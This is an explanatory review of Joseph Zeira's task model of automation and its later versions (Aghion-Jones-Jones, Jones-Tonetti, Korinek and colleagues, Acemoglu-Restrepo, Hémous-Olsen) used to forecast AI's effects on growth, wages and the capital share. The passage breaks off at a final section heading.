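# Joseph Zeira's task model of automation: its limits and criticisms as a tool for forecasting AI

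## Zeira's model and why economists changed it before applying it to AI

The task model is an economic model of automation in which output comes from many separate tasks, such as weaving cloth, driving a truck or reading an X-ray, each done by either workers or machines. A task is automated when it switches from labor to capital, which means machines, buildings and equipment. Joseph Zeira, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built a theory of growth on this idea in 1998, and many economists who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth and wages now start from a version of it. For example, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) projects the effects of AI up to 2030 with a model that adopts "the formal structure of Zeira (1998)".

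Economists don't use the model quite as Zeira wrote it. Taken literally, its implications for the twentieth century don't match what happened, and economists had to change how the tasks combine before the model was much use for forecasting.

### Machines that pay only where wages are high

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) studied the gap between rich and poor countries. He found that only countries with high productivity adopt inventions that save labor but need more capital. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs $20,000 a year. An employer would buy it where that worker earns $30,000, but not where the worker earns $8,000. Adoption makes productive countries even more productive, so a modest initial gap between countries becomes large and lasting.

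Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, gives the condition in a general form. A producer switches to the machine when

R × m ≤ R × k + w × l

Here m is the capital the machine method needs for one unit of the task, k and l are the capital and labor the old method needs, R is the price of using capital for a period, and w is the wage. When w is high relative to R, more machines are worth buying.

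There is a second result, and it is the more hopeful one for workers. As Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, summarize it, demand for labor falls in the tasks that machines take over but rises in the remaining ones, because the people there now work alongside more capital. Wages go up, which makes the next round of machines worth buying. (They credit an earlier economist, Champernowne, with the first task model, in 1961. Zeira put one inside a theory of the whole economy and its growth.)

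### The version that AI economists use

In 2019 Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, boiled the model down to a few lines. They begin with output as a product of tasks:

Y = A × X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … × Xₙ^aₙ

Y is output, A is general productivity, each X is the amount of one task, and the exponents are fixed and add up to one. This is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a formula that raises inputs to fixed exponents and multiplies them. It is convenient because each task takes a constant share of total spending, equal to its exponent, whatever its price. Each unit of a task requires one unit of labor if people still do it, or one unit of capital if it is automated.

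Now add up the weights of the automated tasks and call the sum α. Because spending shares are constant, firms divide the economy's capital K among the automated tasks in proportion to their weights: task i gets the fraction aᵢ/α. They divide labor L among the other tasks in the same way, with aᵢ/(1−α) going to each. Put these amounts back into the product, and the K terms collect into K^α and the L terms into L^(1−α). The leftover constants disappear into A:

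Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

So α is both the weight of the tasks that machines do and the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers get the labor share, 1−α.

To get from here to growth, Aghion and his co-authors assume that the economy invests a constant fraction of its output. In the long run, capital per worker then grows at the same rate as output per worker. Call that rate x. Output per worker grows because A grows, at rate g, and because capital per worker grows, which counts with weight α. That gives x = g + αx, or

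x = g / (1−α)

The division by 1−α is a multiplier. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes machines, and those machines raise output again, in ever smaller rounds. The more tasks machines can do, the more each round adds. With g at 1 percent a year, an α of one third gives growth of 1.5 percent, two thirds gives 3 percent, and 0.9 gives 10 percent. In their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find the same multiplier for an economy in which machines can do all the work but 5 percent of income still goes to land and other natural resources. The capital share rises from 33 to 95 percent, and long-run growth rises more than tenfold.

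The 2019 simplification leaves out much of Zeira's original model. It drops the wage condition, and a footnote assumes that firms use capital wherever they can automate. The economist chooses α, so the amount of automation no longer depends on anything inside the model. A also grows, whereas Nakamura and Zeira criticize the 1998 paper for leaving no room for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that more capital and labor do not explain. People in the AI debate who cite "the Zeira model" for the formula g/(1−α) are citing this simplification.

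### A century without the predicted acceleration

The formula fits the historical record poorly. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so α, growth and the capital share should all have risen throughout the twentieth century. A rise in α from one third to two thirds would alone have doubled the growth rate.

Yet Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Labor's share of income has also stayed near two thirds. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who set them out around 1960. Aghion and colleagues treat the mismatch between Zeira's model and these facts as reason enough to change the model.

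The second fact, that capital's share of income is roughly constant, is less well established. Philip Trammell, in his public review of the 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for the Unjournal, points out that the capital share has risen, both recently and over the longer run. Korinek and colleagues start their projections from a labor share of 60 percent. But the objection to Zeira's model doesn't require exactly constant shares, because a drift of several percentage points is still far from a labor share that falls toward zero.

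Zeira acknowledged that part of the problem in his 2006 paper, conceding that the vanishing labor share "has not happened in the last two centuries." He added a second kind of good, services such as teaching and the arts, that no machine can help to make. If households spend two thirds of their consumption on such services, labor's share settles at about 60 percent. This fits the past, but only because he assumed that services cannot be automated, and a forecaster of AI wants to know whether they can be.

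Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed another solution, in which people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and his co-authors kept the list of tasks fixed and changed the rule for combining them.

### Tasks that cannot stand in for one another

The rule depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, firms use roughly 10σ percent more of it relative to the rest. With Cobb-Douglas, σ is one, so the extra quantity cancels the lower price and the task's share of spending stays the same. If σ is 0.5, quantity rises by only about 5 percent, and its share shrinks.

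Aghion and colleagues therefore switched to a CES production function, which can take any constant elasticity ("CES" stands for constant elasticity of substitution), and set σ below one:

Y = A × (sum over all tasks of X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

A σ below one makes ρ negative. The published chapter misprints this condition as ρ > 0, but a copy on Charles Jones's website corrects it. The sign matters because a positive ρ would make tasks easy substitutes and reverse most of what follows. Trammell found five other errors while reviewing the chapter, none of which overturns its main conclusions.

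With a negative ρ, a scarce task can hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026) illustrate this in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. With a short list of tasks, if the output of all but one becomes infinite, total output is still finite and equals the output of the remaining task, called a weak link. This cannot happen under Cobb-Douglas, because enough output from the other tasks can make up for a shortage in one task as long as its output is above zero.

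Weak links also lead to the Baumol effect. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that activities with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of spending, while those with fast growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy. Total growth then depends more and more on the slow activities, which in the 2019 model are the tasks that people still do.

### The race between automation and cheap capital

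Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines do, with all tasks equally important. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labor. From this Aghion and his co-authors derive how income divides:

capital share / labor share = (β / (1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

More automation raises the capital share by raising β, but more capital per worker lowers it because ρ is negative. As capital per worker grows, automated goods become abundant and their prices fall, but buyers don't increase their purchases enough to make up for the lower prices.

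For example, if σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1. If capital per worker is 4 and machines do half the tasks, the ratio is 1² / 4, or one quarter, and capital gets 20 percent of income. If machines do two thirds of the tasks, the ratio is 2² / 4, or one, and capital gets 50 percent. If capital per worker then grows to 16 with no further automation, the capital share falls back to 20 percent.

| Tasks automated | Capital per worker | Capital share, σ = 1 | Capital share, σ = 0.5 |
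|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 2/3 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 67% | 20% |

A century of heavy automation can therefore leave the capital share about where it began if capital accumulates fast enough to offset the automation, but the model doesn't guarantee that it will. Aghion and colleagues say that which effect dominates depends on how quickly automation proceeds, and that economists don't know enough to specify this. So they try out different paths for β.

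In the most influential of these paths, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, say 1 percent. The share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Because the same number of workers are spread over fewer tasks, each remaining task gets 1 percent more labor every year, and there are also 1 percent fewer scarce tasks to limit output. With σ = 0.5 and plentiful capital, these two gains add up, and growth settles at about 2 percent a year. After 300 years, machines do 95 percent of the tasks and growth is still about 2 percent. In the chapter's own simulation, the capital share rises gradually from zero and levels off at around one third, even as the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100 percent.

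This version fits history much better than the one it replaced. Trammell thinks it belongs in "all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory", and counts its gently rising capital share in its favor, since that roughly matches the data. He also argues that, in this ordinary-looking model of past automation, AI could take over almost any fraction of human jobs without a break in the growth rate or in labor's share.

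Balanced growth requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, but real machines also get better at tasks they already do (the chapter's example runs from the plow to the tractor to the combine harvester to GPS). When the authors let A grow as well, balance generally fails, and growth, the capital share or both tend to rise. In one simulation they choose β to keep the capital share constant, and growth accelerates. In another they switch automation on and off every thirty years. This produces more realistic-looking swings, but Trammell calls it "rather ad hoc".

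Later work has relaxed the condition. Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu obtained steady growth in a model with well short of full automation, because better machines lower the capital share while further automation raises it.

### Who supplies the capital?

In both versions of the model, the economy invests a fixed fraction of its output. In the weak-link version, that fraction strongly affects capital's share of income. With σ = 0.5 and A set to one, the long-run capital share in the steady path above equals the sum of the growth rate and the rate at which capital wears out, divided by the investment rate. Growth of 2 percent, wear of 5 percent and investment of 20 percent of output give a capital share of 35 percent. If investment is 10 percent instead, the capital share is 70 percent. If investment is just below 7 percent, capital can no longer keep pace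 with automation, and its share climbs toward all of income.

Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, considers this the chapter's main omission. He argues that a constant saving rate "isn't well grounded" in either standard way of modelling savers. His own research uses overlapping-generations models, in which people save from their wages when young and spend the savings in retirement. In these models, automation moves income from young workers who save to old owners of capital who spend, so the economy saves less. In some cases the loss of saving outweighs the gain in productivity, and later generations end up poorer than they would have been without automation. The 2019 model cannot produce that outcome. Its authors replied to the two evaluations together: "They make many excellent points, and we agree with them all."

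Trammell and Korinek argue that a falling saving rate could not stop an acceleration once machines can replace labor throughout the economy. At that point the return on capital depends on how productive machines are, and it keeps rising as they improve. A dollar invested at a constant 10 percent, compounded continuously, grows to about $150 in fifty years. If the return starts at 10 percent and itself rises by 3 percent a year, the dollar grows to about $110,000. Their argument uses the standard condition for an investor who weighs consumption now against consumption later:

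c(t) / c(0) = (e^(−δt) × R(t))^(1/η)

Here c is consumption per person, δ is impatience, R(t) is what an invested dollar has grown to by date t, and η measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. R(t) grows faster than any exponential. For any fixed δ and η, the consumption that investors plan for also grows faster than any exponential, and they can reach it only by continuing to invest. This fails only if η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer.

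This argument is convincing for an investor who plans across the whole period, but it doesn't really answer Benzell, whose savers live for one generation. If wages stop growing, the young cannot save more than they earn, however high the return, so capital stops accumulating unless the old reinvest or leave bequests. One piece of evidence in the same survey suggests that owners of capital might do so, since people who live mainly off capital currently save a larger share of their income than people who live off wages. The argument also applies only once machines substitute well for labor in all tasks. While weak links remain, the saving rate still affects how much workers gain.

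Korinek and colleagues assume, without modelling savers, that the capital stock ends up 3 percent larger for every 1 percent that AI adds to the price of using capital. In the middle of their three scenarios, wages in 2030 are then about 1.9 percent higher than they would be without AI. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the gain would be 5.5 percent.

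## How far unautomated tasks hold back growth

Weak links are the main reason many growth economists expect AI to change growth slowly, even if the technology itself keeps improving fast. Their argument has three premises:

1. Tasks are complements (σ is below one), so a shortage of one task limits total output.
2. People will go on doing some essential tasks for a long time.
3. People improve slowly at the tasks they do.

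If all of these are true, growth stays moderate until machines do nearly all tasks. Computers are the usual precedent. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US growth stayed near 2 percent a year, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which summarizes Charles Jones's article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

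Most of the disagreement is about numbers: how far below one σ is, and how long "a long time" will be.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Suppose those tasks account for a share s of total cost. In the CES formula, each group of tasks adds a term with the negative exponent ρ, so the term for these tasks shrinks to zero as their output grows. The other tasks' term used to be a fraction 1 − s of the total, and now it is the whole total. So output raised to the power ρ falls to 1 − s times its old value. Since ρ = (σ−1)/σ,

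new output / old output = (1 / (1−s))^(σ / (1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is one, and unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. They roughly estimate that cognitive labor is a third of GDP. The table gives the factor by which output rises for these two shares and two larger ones.

| Share of cost with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
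|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 1/3 (cognitive labor) | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.38 |
| 1/2 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The value of σ hardly matters for software, but it matters a great deal for anything as broad as cognitive work, so people who agree on the model can still disagree about whether the gain is 14 percent or 238 percent. According to Conversable Economist, one of Jones's illustrative calculations has AI replacing all cognitive labor, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rising by 19 percent. If the calculation uses this formula, σ must be about 0.2, whereas a σ of 0.5 would make GDP double.

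The formula also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so cognitive workers produce nothing after AI replaces them. If they all moved to manual jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19, assuming capital and manual labor each make up a third of the original costs. Real workers wouldn't move so smoothly, and even a 48 percent gain is far from unlimited. But the formula probably underestimates the eventual gain when AI replaces a lot of people.

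### The evidence for a low σ

Jones and Tonetti infer σ from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do, and also automate more tasks. The capital-labor elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so σ should be smaller.

Most estimates of the capital-labor elasticity are below one. In a 2022 review, Gechert and colleagues put the average estimate at 0.3. Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

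These numbers support a σ below one, but not 0.3 specifically. If the true upper bound is 0.7, σ could easily be 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues assume. Their value traces back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates range from below one to above one, where there are no weak links.

Computers' share of income is more vivid evidence. In the late 1990s, their share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent. Since 2000 it has fallen to about 3.0 percent, although firms now have far more computing power. When σ is below one, an input's share of income should fall as its price collapses.

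A σ well above one would probably have produced a rising share, so the decline is some evidence against a σ that high. But the share is for a tool that people operate, so we can't infer from its decline how many of the surrounding tasks, such as deciding what to compute, AI will take over. In the model, that depends on which tasks machines can do, not on σ.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to simulate future growth. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output funds research that produces more ideas. One simulation assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in US private business since 1950. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year.

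In both simulations, people get better at any task by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure the authors chose "via introspection" to fit the low rates in their historical estimates. They ask how much better a college graduate today is than a 1950 graduate at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. The answer is probably not much, which seems right for unaided work, but people increasingly work with AI. Even in their most modest scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that a worker using AI gets about 35 percent more done per task, a gain that would take sixty years at 0.5 percent a year.

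The results have changed between drafts. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version, income in 2060 was 19 percent higher if past trends continued than if growth stayed constant. In the March version, the figure was 13 percent. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), which has the newest full set of charts, dated 1 May, shows a gain of about 15 percent in 2060. Growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year toward 3 percent over several decades.

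The fast simulation gives very different results, with growth in 2040 of just under 10 percent in the March draft and 13 percent in the May draft. In the March draft, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No actual economy can have infinite income, so that date is best read as the point by which the model has stopped being usable.

The authors try three assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, the capital share goes to 100 percent and growth explodes. If about 3 percent of tasks stay with people forever, the capital share falls to zero and growth ends up at 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In an intermediate case, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and the capital share stays near its present level. (Their examples of work that people may keep for decades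 include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.)

If past trends continue, these three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. So we can't use historical data to determine which path the economy is on, but a forecast for 2040 doesn't depend on which one it is.

### How close the slow future is to an explosion

In the intermediate case, whether growth eventually explodes depends on one number, which measures how strongly the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas reinforces itself:

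Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θℓ + θk × capital share / labor share)

The first factor, the long-run effect of research spending on the stock of ideas, is one third in the calibration, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. The parameters θℓ and θk measure how much new ideas improve people and machines, respectively, at their tasks. If Φ is below one, the feedback dies down and growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth, but if Φ is above one, growth explodes.

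Φ is 2.06 for the computer-like future. For the continuation of the past it is 0.95, just below the threshold. Even then, with population growing at 1 percent a year, the formula gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate.

A rough version of Φ in terms of measurable quantities shows how little it would take to cross the line:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of output

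The automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With improvement of 0.5 percent, automation of 1.7 percent, σ = 0.3 and output growth of 3 percent, Φ is 0.98. An automation rate of 1.75 percent would raise Φ to 1. Changing only σ, to 0.5, would raise it to 1.3. In the January draft, the feedback was already strong enough for an explosion.

Yet that January version had income only 4 percent above trend in 2040. Growth accelerates slowly on both sides of the threshold when the model is close to it. Over the next few decades, the speed of automation therefore matters much more than whether growth eventually explodes in the model.

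### How fast machines take over the rest

Jones and Tonetti used a language model, OpenAI's Deep Research, to measure the historical rate of automation. They had it list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti warned in the January draft that this measurement was the weakest part of their results.

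Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) accepts the model but predicts faster growth than the paper does. Its author expects robots that do general labor as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. It also reports that by July the paper used a σ of 0.2, and that the paper's fastest case was still 13 percent growth in 2040.

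The point about σ is partly right. In the model, once machines do every task, growth explodes whatever σ is. But some machine tasks would still be scarcer than others, and the post itself expects energy to become a limit. The argument depends mostly on the prediction about robots. That prediction is based largely on measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that AI can complete increasingly long computer tasks, and on the claim that this trend will carry over to physical work. Robots have to be manufactured and have to work in real homes and on building sites, so the claim needs more support than the post gives.

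Very fast growth doesn't require capable robots, though, at least for a few years. Korinek and colleagues, writing in September 2026, keep σ at 0.5 and leave physical work to people. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. By 2030 their three scenarios look like this:

| Scenario | Share of all work done with AI | GDP relative to no AI |
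|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows at 15 percent a year in 2030. This is mostly a large one-time gain arriving over a few years, and weak links limit its eventual size. Even so, the economy would be growing about seven times as fast as usual during those years.

The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. It also includes a survey of 10,980 US adults, whose median answers imply roughly the substantial scenario. This shows what the public expects, but most respondents have no special knowledge of growth. Labor-market data up to 2026 showed only muted effects, which fits both a modest future and the early part of an extreme one.

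### Small forecasts that don't depend on weak links

The best-known forecast of a small effect came from Daron Acemoglu in 2024. As Jones and Tonetti summarize it, AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade, or less than about 1 percent in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7 percent in total.

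People often cite Acemoglu's estimate alongside the weak-link argument, but the method behind it barely uses σ. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result that a small cost saving raises total productivity in proportion to the share of spending it applies to. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use,

gain in TFP ≈ labor share × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × cost saving

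For the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, and the calculation doesn't include σ. A forecaster gets a small number by assuming that AI affects few tasks, spreads slowly or saves little on each task, and those assumptions can go out of date quickly. By 2030, the modest scenario already slightly exceeds Acemoglu's estimate.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus took a different approach in 2021, searching economic data for signs of an approaching "singularity", a point after which growth would accelerate sharply. These signs included faster productivity growth and a rising capital share. He concluded that the singularity was not near. That was a reasonable reading of his data, but such tests can only detect an acceleration that has begun to affect the statistics. Jones and Tonetti's data have a similar limitation because the series end between 2017 and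 2023, before most firms had used a large language model.

### Aiming research at the bottlenecks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task they can do, in fixed proportions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that innovators would target the bottlenecks, because that would earn them the most. This is a good point, because the Baumol effect also raises the reward for automating the scarce tasks.

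But firms have always had that incentive to automate their most expensive work, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. The objection succeeds only if AI makes research easier to direct, or makes the remaining tasks easier to automate than earlier ones were.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a stock of AI labor that grows through investment and can replace people, which would relieve the shortage of human labor. But a digital worker that substitutes perfectly for a person in a task is formally a kind of capital, and the model already has capital that can do this. Adding digital workers changes the forecast if they can do tasks that the simulations leave to people, so the argument is again about how fast tasks are automated.

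A third suggestion, that AI may change how research works, could matter more. If scientists can use AI to find and combine earlier results, φ goes up. Raising it from −2 to −1.8 moves Φ from 0.95 to about 1.02 in the slow simulation. Coey doesn't estimate the change and admits that the evidence so far is anecdotal. But economists estimated φ from decades of human research, so their estimates are an unreliable guide to research that machines increasingly do.

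Korinek and colleagues find that feedback through research adds very little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Because research spending follows GDP, a lasting increase in GDP of about a third would raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but only over decades. Their model also has no loop in which better AI speeds up the automation of further tasks. Any gains from AI improving AI are already included in the productivity figures they assume at the start.

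They say this makes the estimate a likely lower bound. They contrast it with work by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in which automating research can produce explosive growth. Anton Korinek is an author of both, so the difference comes from what each model includes, and in part from the first model's short horizon.

Sceptics answer that research has weak links too. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor, 2026) reprints the abstract in which Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This was a fair description of research with earlier computers, but it is a weaker guide to AI systems that can choose their own approach to a problem. Even so, many experiments still need laboratories, equipment and time.

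## The fixed list of tasks, and Hémous and Olsen's model of new products

Aghion and colleagues, and later Jones and Tonetti, assume a fixed list of tasks, so automation can only reduce the number left for people. But many people now earn a living from work that nobody did a century ago.

In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) built a model in which researchers can either automate an old task or create a new one that people do better than machines. If the two kinds of research keep pace, labor's share of income stays stable, as in the Kaldor facts. When automation runs ahead, labor becomes cheaper, so firms gain less from automating and more from creating tasks for people, which tends to restore the balance. But if capital is too cheap relative to wages in the long run, this correction fails and machines end up doing every task.

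The correction can be slow or weak. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used industry data to explain why US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades, before large language models were available. They found that machines had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks had created less work than before. Slower productivity growth also contributed.

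### When a longer list makes the economy poorer

Jones and Tonetti accept that entering data into a spreadsheet is a new task. They keep the list fixed because, with σ below one, every new task is one more weak link. To see why, spread L workers evenly over N tasks, so that each task gets L/N of them. The CES formula then adds up N identical terms:

Y = (N × (L/N)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = L × N^(1/(σ−1))

If σ is 2, the exponent on N is 1, and doubling the number of tasks doubles output. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −2, and doubling the number of tasks cuts output to a quarter. Output falls in the second case because each task has half as many workers and twice as many scarce tasks limit the total.

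These sizes shouldn't be taken literally. At σ = 0.9, doubling the list cuts output to about a thousandth, and at σ = 1.1 it multiplies output by about a thousand. No real economy is that sensitive to whether σ is just below or just above one. The word "task" probably has two meanings here. With σ below one, a task is a step that production can't do without, such as sewing the seams of a shirt. An extra required step raises costs, so a firm wouldn't add one if it had a choice. With σ above one, a "task" is more like a product, which buyers can choose not to buy. The estimates of σ in the previous section come mostly from how firms combine capital and labor, so they are evidence about steps but provide little evidence about products.

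Jones and Tonetti handle novelty by adding "new procedures" for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Firms use whichever procedure is cheapest, so a new procedure is mathematically equivalent to a worker or machine getting better at the task. Repairing a computer would then be part of a modern procedure for a task such as keeping accounts.

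This is a sensible way to describe farming, but it leaves out most of what Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted to explain. Jones and Tonetti also assume that a task never goes back from machines to people. A new procedure that uses people can therefore delay the automation of a task, but it can't increase the share of tasks that people do.

Jones and Tonetti tried a version with two layers, in which products substitute for one another and each product needs its own complementary tasks. A new product could then bring new tasks. They report that this version gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated, so they left it for future research. The two-layer version is probably more realistic, since it lets new products add to output even when every step in making them is essential.

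Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the arithmetic differently. Each new task in their model replaces an old one, so N never changes. Nakamura and Zeira doubt that tasks disappear like this, and point out that people still grow wheat and olives, as they did in ancient times. They think tasks change over time, which is close to Jones and Tonetti's view of procedures.

### Hémous and Olsen's model

Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *The Rise of the Machines*, drop the fixed list and model an economy in which researchers keep inventing products. The products substitute for one another, so a longer list makes the economy richer. Making any product takes both low-skill and high-skill work:

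output of a product = (low-skill work)^b × (high-skill work)^(1−b)

People do all the work on a new product at first. If researchers later automate it, machines can do the low-skill part but not the high-skill part. High-skill workers also do all the research, and they divide it between inventing new products and automating existing ones.

Automating a product takes research time, and the saving depends on low-skill workers' wages. Firms therefore automate little while these wages are low, and more as they rise. This brings back the wage condition from Zeira's original model, which the 2019 simplification had dropped.

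In the online appendix to *The Rise of the Machines*, Hémous and Olsen (2020) simulate an economy that goes through three phases over 400 years. It grows about 2 percent a year at the start and at the end. The skill premium in the table is the ratio of high-skill to low-skill wages.

| Phase | Low-skill wage growth | High-skill wage growth | Skill premium | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little automation (years 0–100) | about 2% | about 2% | steady | roughly steady |
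| 2: rapid automation (years 100–250) | falls to about 1% | rises to almost 4% | rises fastest | falls |
| 3: automated share of products levels off | about 1% | about 2% | rises more slowly | levels off |

During the second phase, research on automation reaches 4 percent of GDP. Low-skill wages keep growing throughout this simulation, but in others they fall for a while, for example if each automated product makes the next one easier to automate. Wages can fall because firms pay for the research up front. If firms had to pay for automation every year, they would stop automating as soon as wages dropped.

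The third phase has a simple formula behind it. Let w be the low-skill wage and σₚ the elasticity of substitution between products. If the price of machines is constant, a rise in w makes unautomated products more expensive relative to automated ones, in proportion to w^b. Buyers move away from them, and their share of spending falls in proportion to w^(−b(σₚ−1)). Almost all low-skill income eventually comes from these products, so w × L is proportional to Y × w^(−b(σₚ−1)). Rearranging gives

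growth of w = growth of Y / (1 + b(σₚ−1))

The simulation uses b = 2/3 and σₚ = 3, so low-skill wages grow at three sevenths of the rate of the economy, or about 0.86 percent a year. Over a century, output grows about sevenfold and low-skill wages slightly more than double. Low-skill workers' share of income shrinks toward zero, even though their wages keep rising.

If tasks are weak links, the Baumol effect would raise the share of spending that goes to work machines can't do. But in Hémous and Olsen's model, buyers can switch to products that machines helped to make.

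Labor never disappears from this economy, though. Every product needs high-skill workers, whose share of income rises, and new products keep creating work for low-skill workers. In one simulation, doubling the productivity of automation research makes the second phase start earlier and lowers low-skill wages for a time. But inventing also becomes more profitable, because inventors can expect to automate their products sooner. The extra products that result eventually raise low-skill wages above what they would otherwise have been.

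### How well the model fits the United States

Hémous and Olsen calibrate their model to the United States by choosing parameters to match the skill premium, the labor share and output per hour from 1963 to 2012, and the stock of equipment relative to GDP up to 2000. They take the number of high-skill workers from the data. They report that the model reproduces the paths of the skill premium, the labor share and labor productivity.

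Hémous and Olsen chose the model's parameters to fit these series, so a good fit shows that the mechanism could explain the trends, but is weaker evidence that it does, especially since they set the weight on each series partly by how easily the model matches it. Patent data provide more direct support. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that firms facing higher low-skill wages produced more automation inventions in machinery, but not more inventions of other kinds (details are in the appendix).

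In this richer version, a mix of equipment and high-skill work replaces low-skill workers, and high-skill work has an estimated weight of 73 percent in the mix. So the automation that fits the US data from 1963 to 2012 relied heavily on skilled people. AI can do some of the high-skill work itself, including research, and the model cannot represent that.

Retraining has the same problem. To account for US trends since the 1960s, Hémous and Olsen (2014), in an early draft of *The Rise of the Machines*, used a version of the model in which workers can move into high-skill jobs. Those who move earn more, and the low-skill workers who remain face less competition. This helps much less if machines are also taking over the jobs people retrain for.

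Forecasters can still learn from the model that rising wages can themselves set off a wave of automation of low-skill work, and that labor's share of income can fall for decades while wages grow. But they can't use it to predict when AI will replace high-skill workers, or what would happen to wages afterwards.

### Zeira adds new tasks to his own model

Zeira returned to the question in his 2018 paper with Nakamura. They assume that firms adopt every new task and every new machine, and that labor's share of income doesn't go to zero. Adopting every new task requires σ to be above one, since otherwise adding a task would lower output. From these assumptions, they prove that unemployment caused by automation eventually disappears.

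The proof starts from the cost of machines. Each further task needs a more expensive machine, so automation can continue only if wages keep rising. Wages rise enough only if people have more and more tasks to spread across, because crowding workers into the same few jobs would hold down their pay. If automation never runs out, the number of human tasks must therefore grow faster than the number of automated ones. Displaced workers spend one period looking for a new job, and

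share of workers displaced ≈ tasks newly automated / tasks that people were doing

If machines take over 2 of 100 human tasks in a year, about 2 percent of workers lose their jobs, but if they later take over 5 of 1,000, only 0.5 percent do. Long-run growth in this model comes entirely from the growing number of human tasks.

The result is surprising, but it depends on assuming much of what a forecaster of AI wants to find out. Nakamura and Zeira themselves describe the lasting labor share as "actually an assumption on the future", and they advise caution about using the result as a prediction. They argue that the price of machines can't fall too far because labor's share would then vanish. That follows from the assumption, so it gives no independent reason to think machines will stay expensive.

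### If machines can do new tasks from the start

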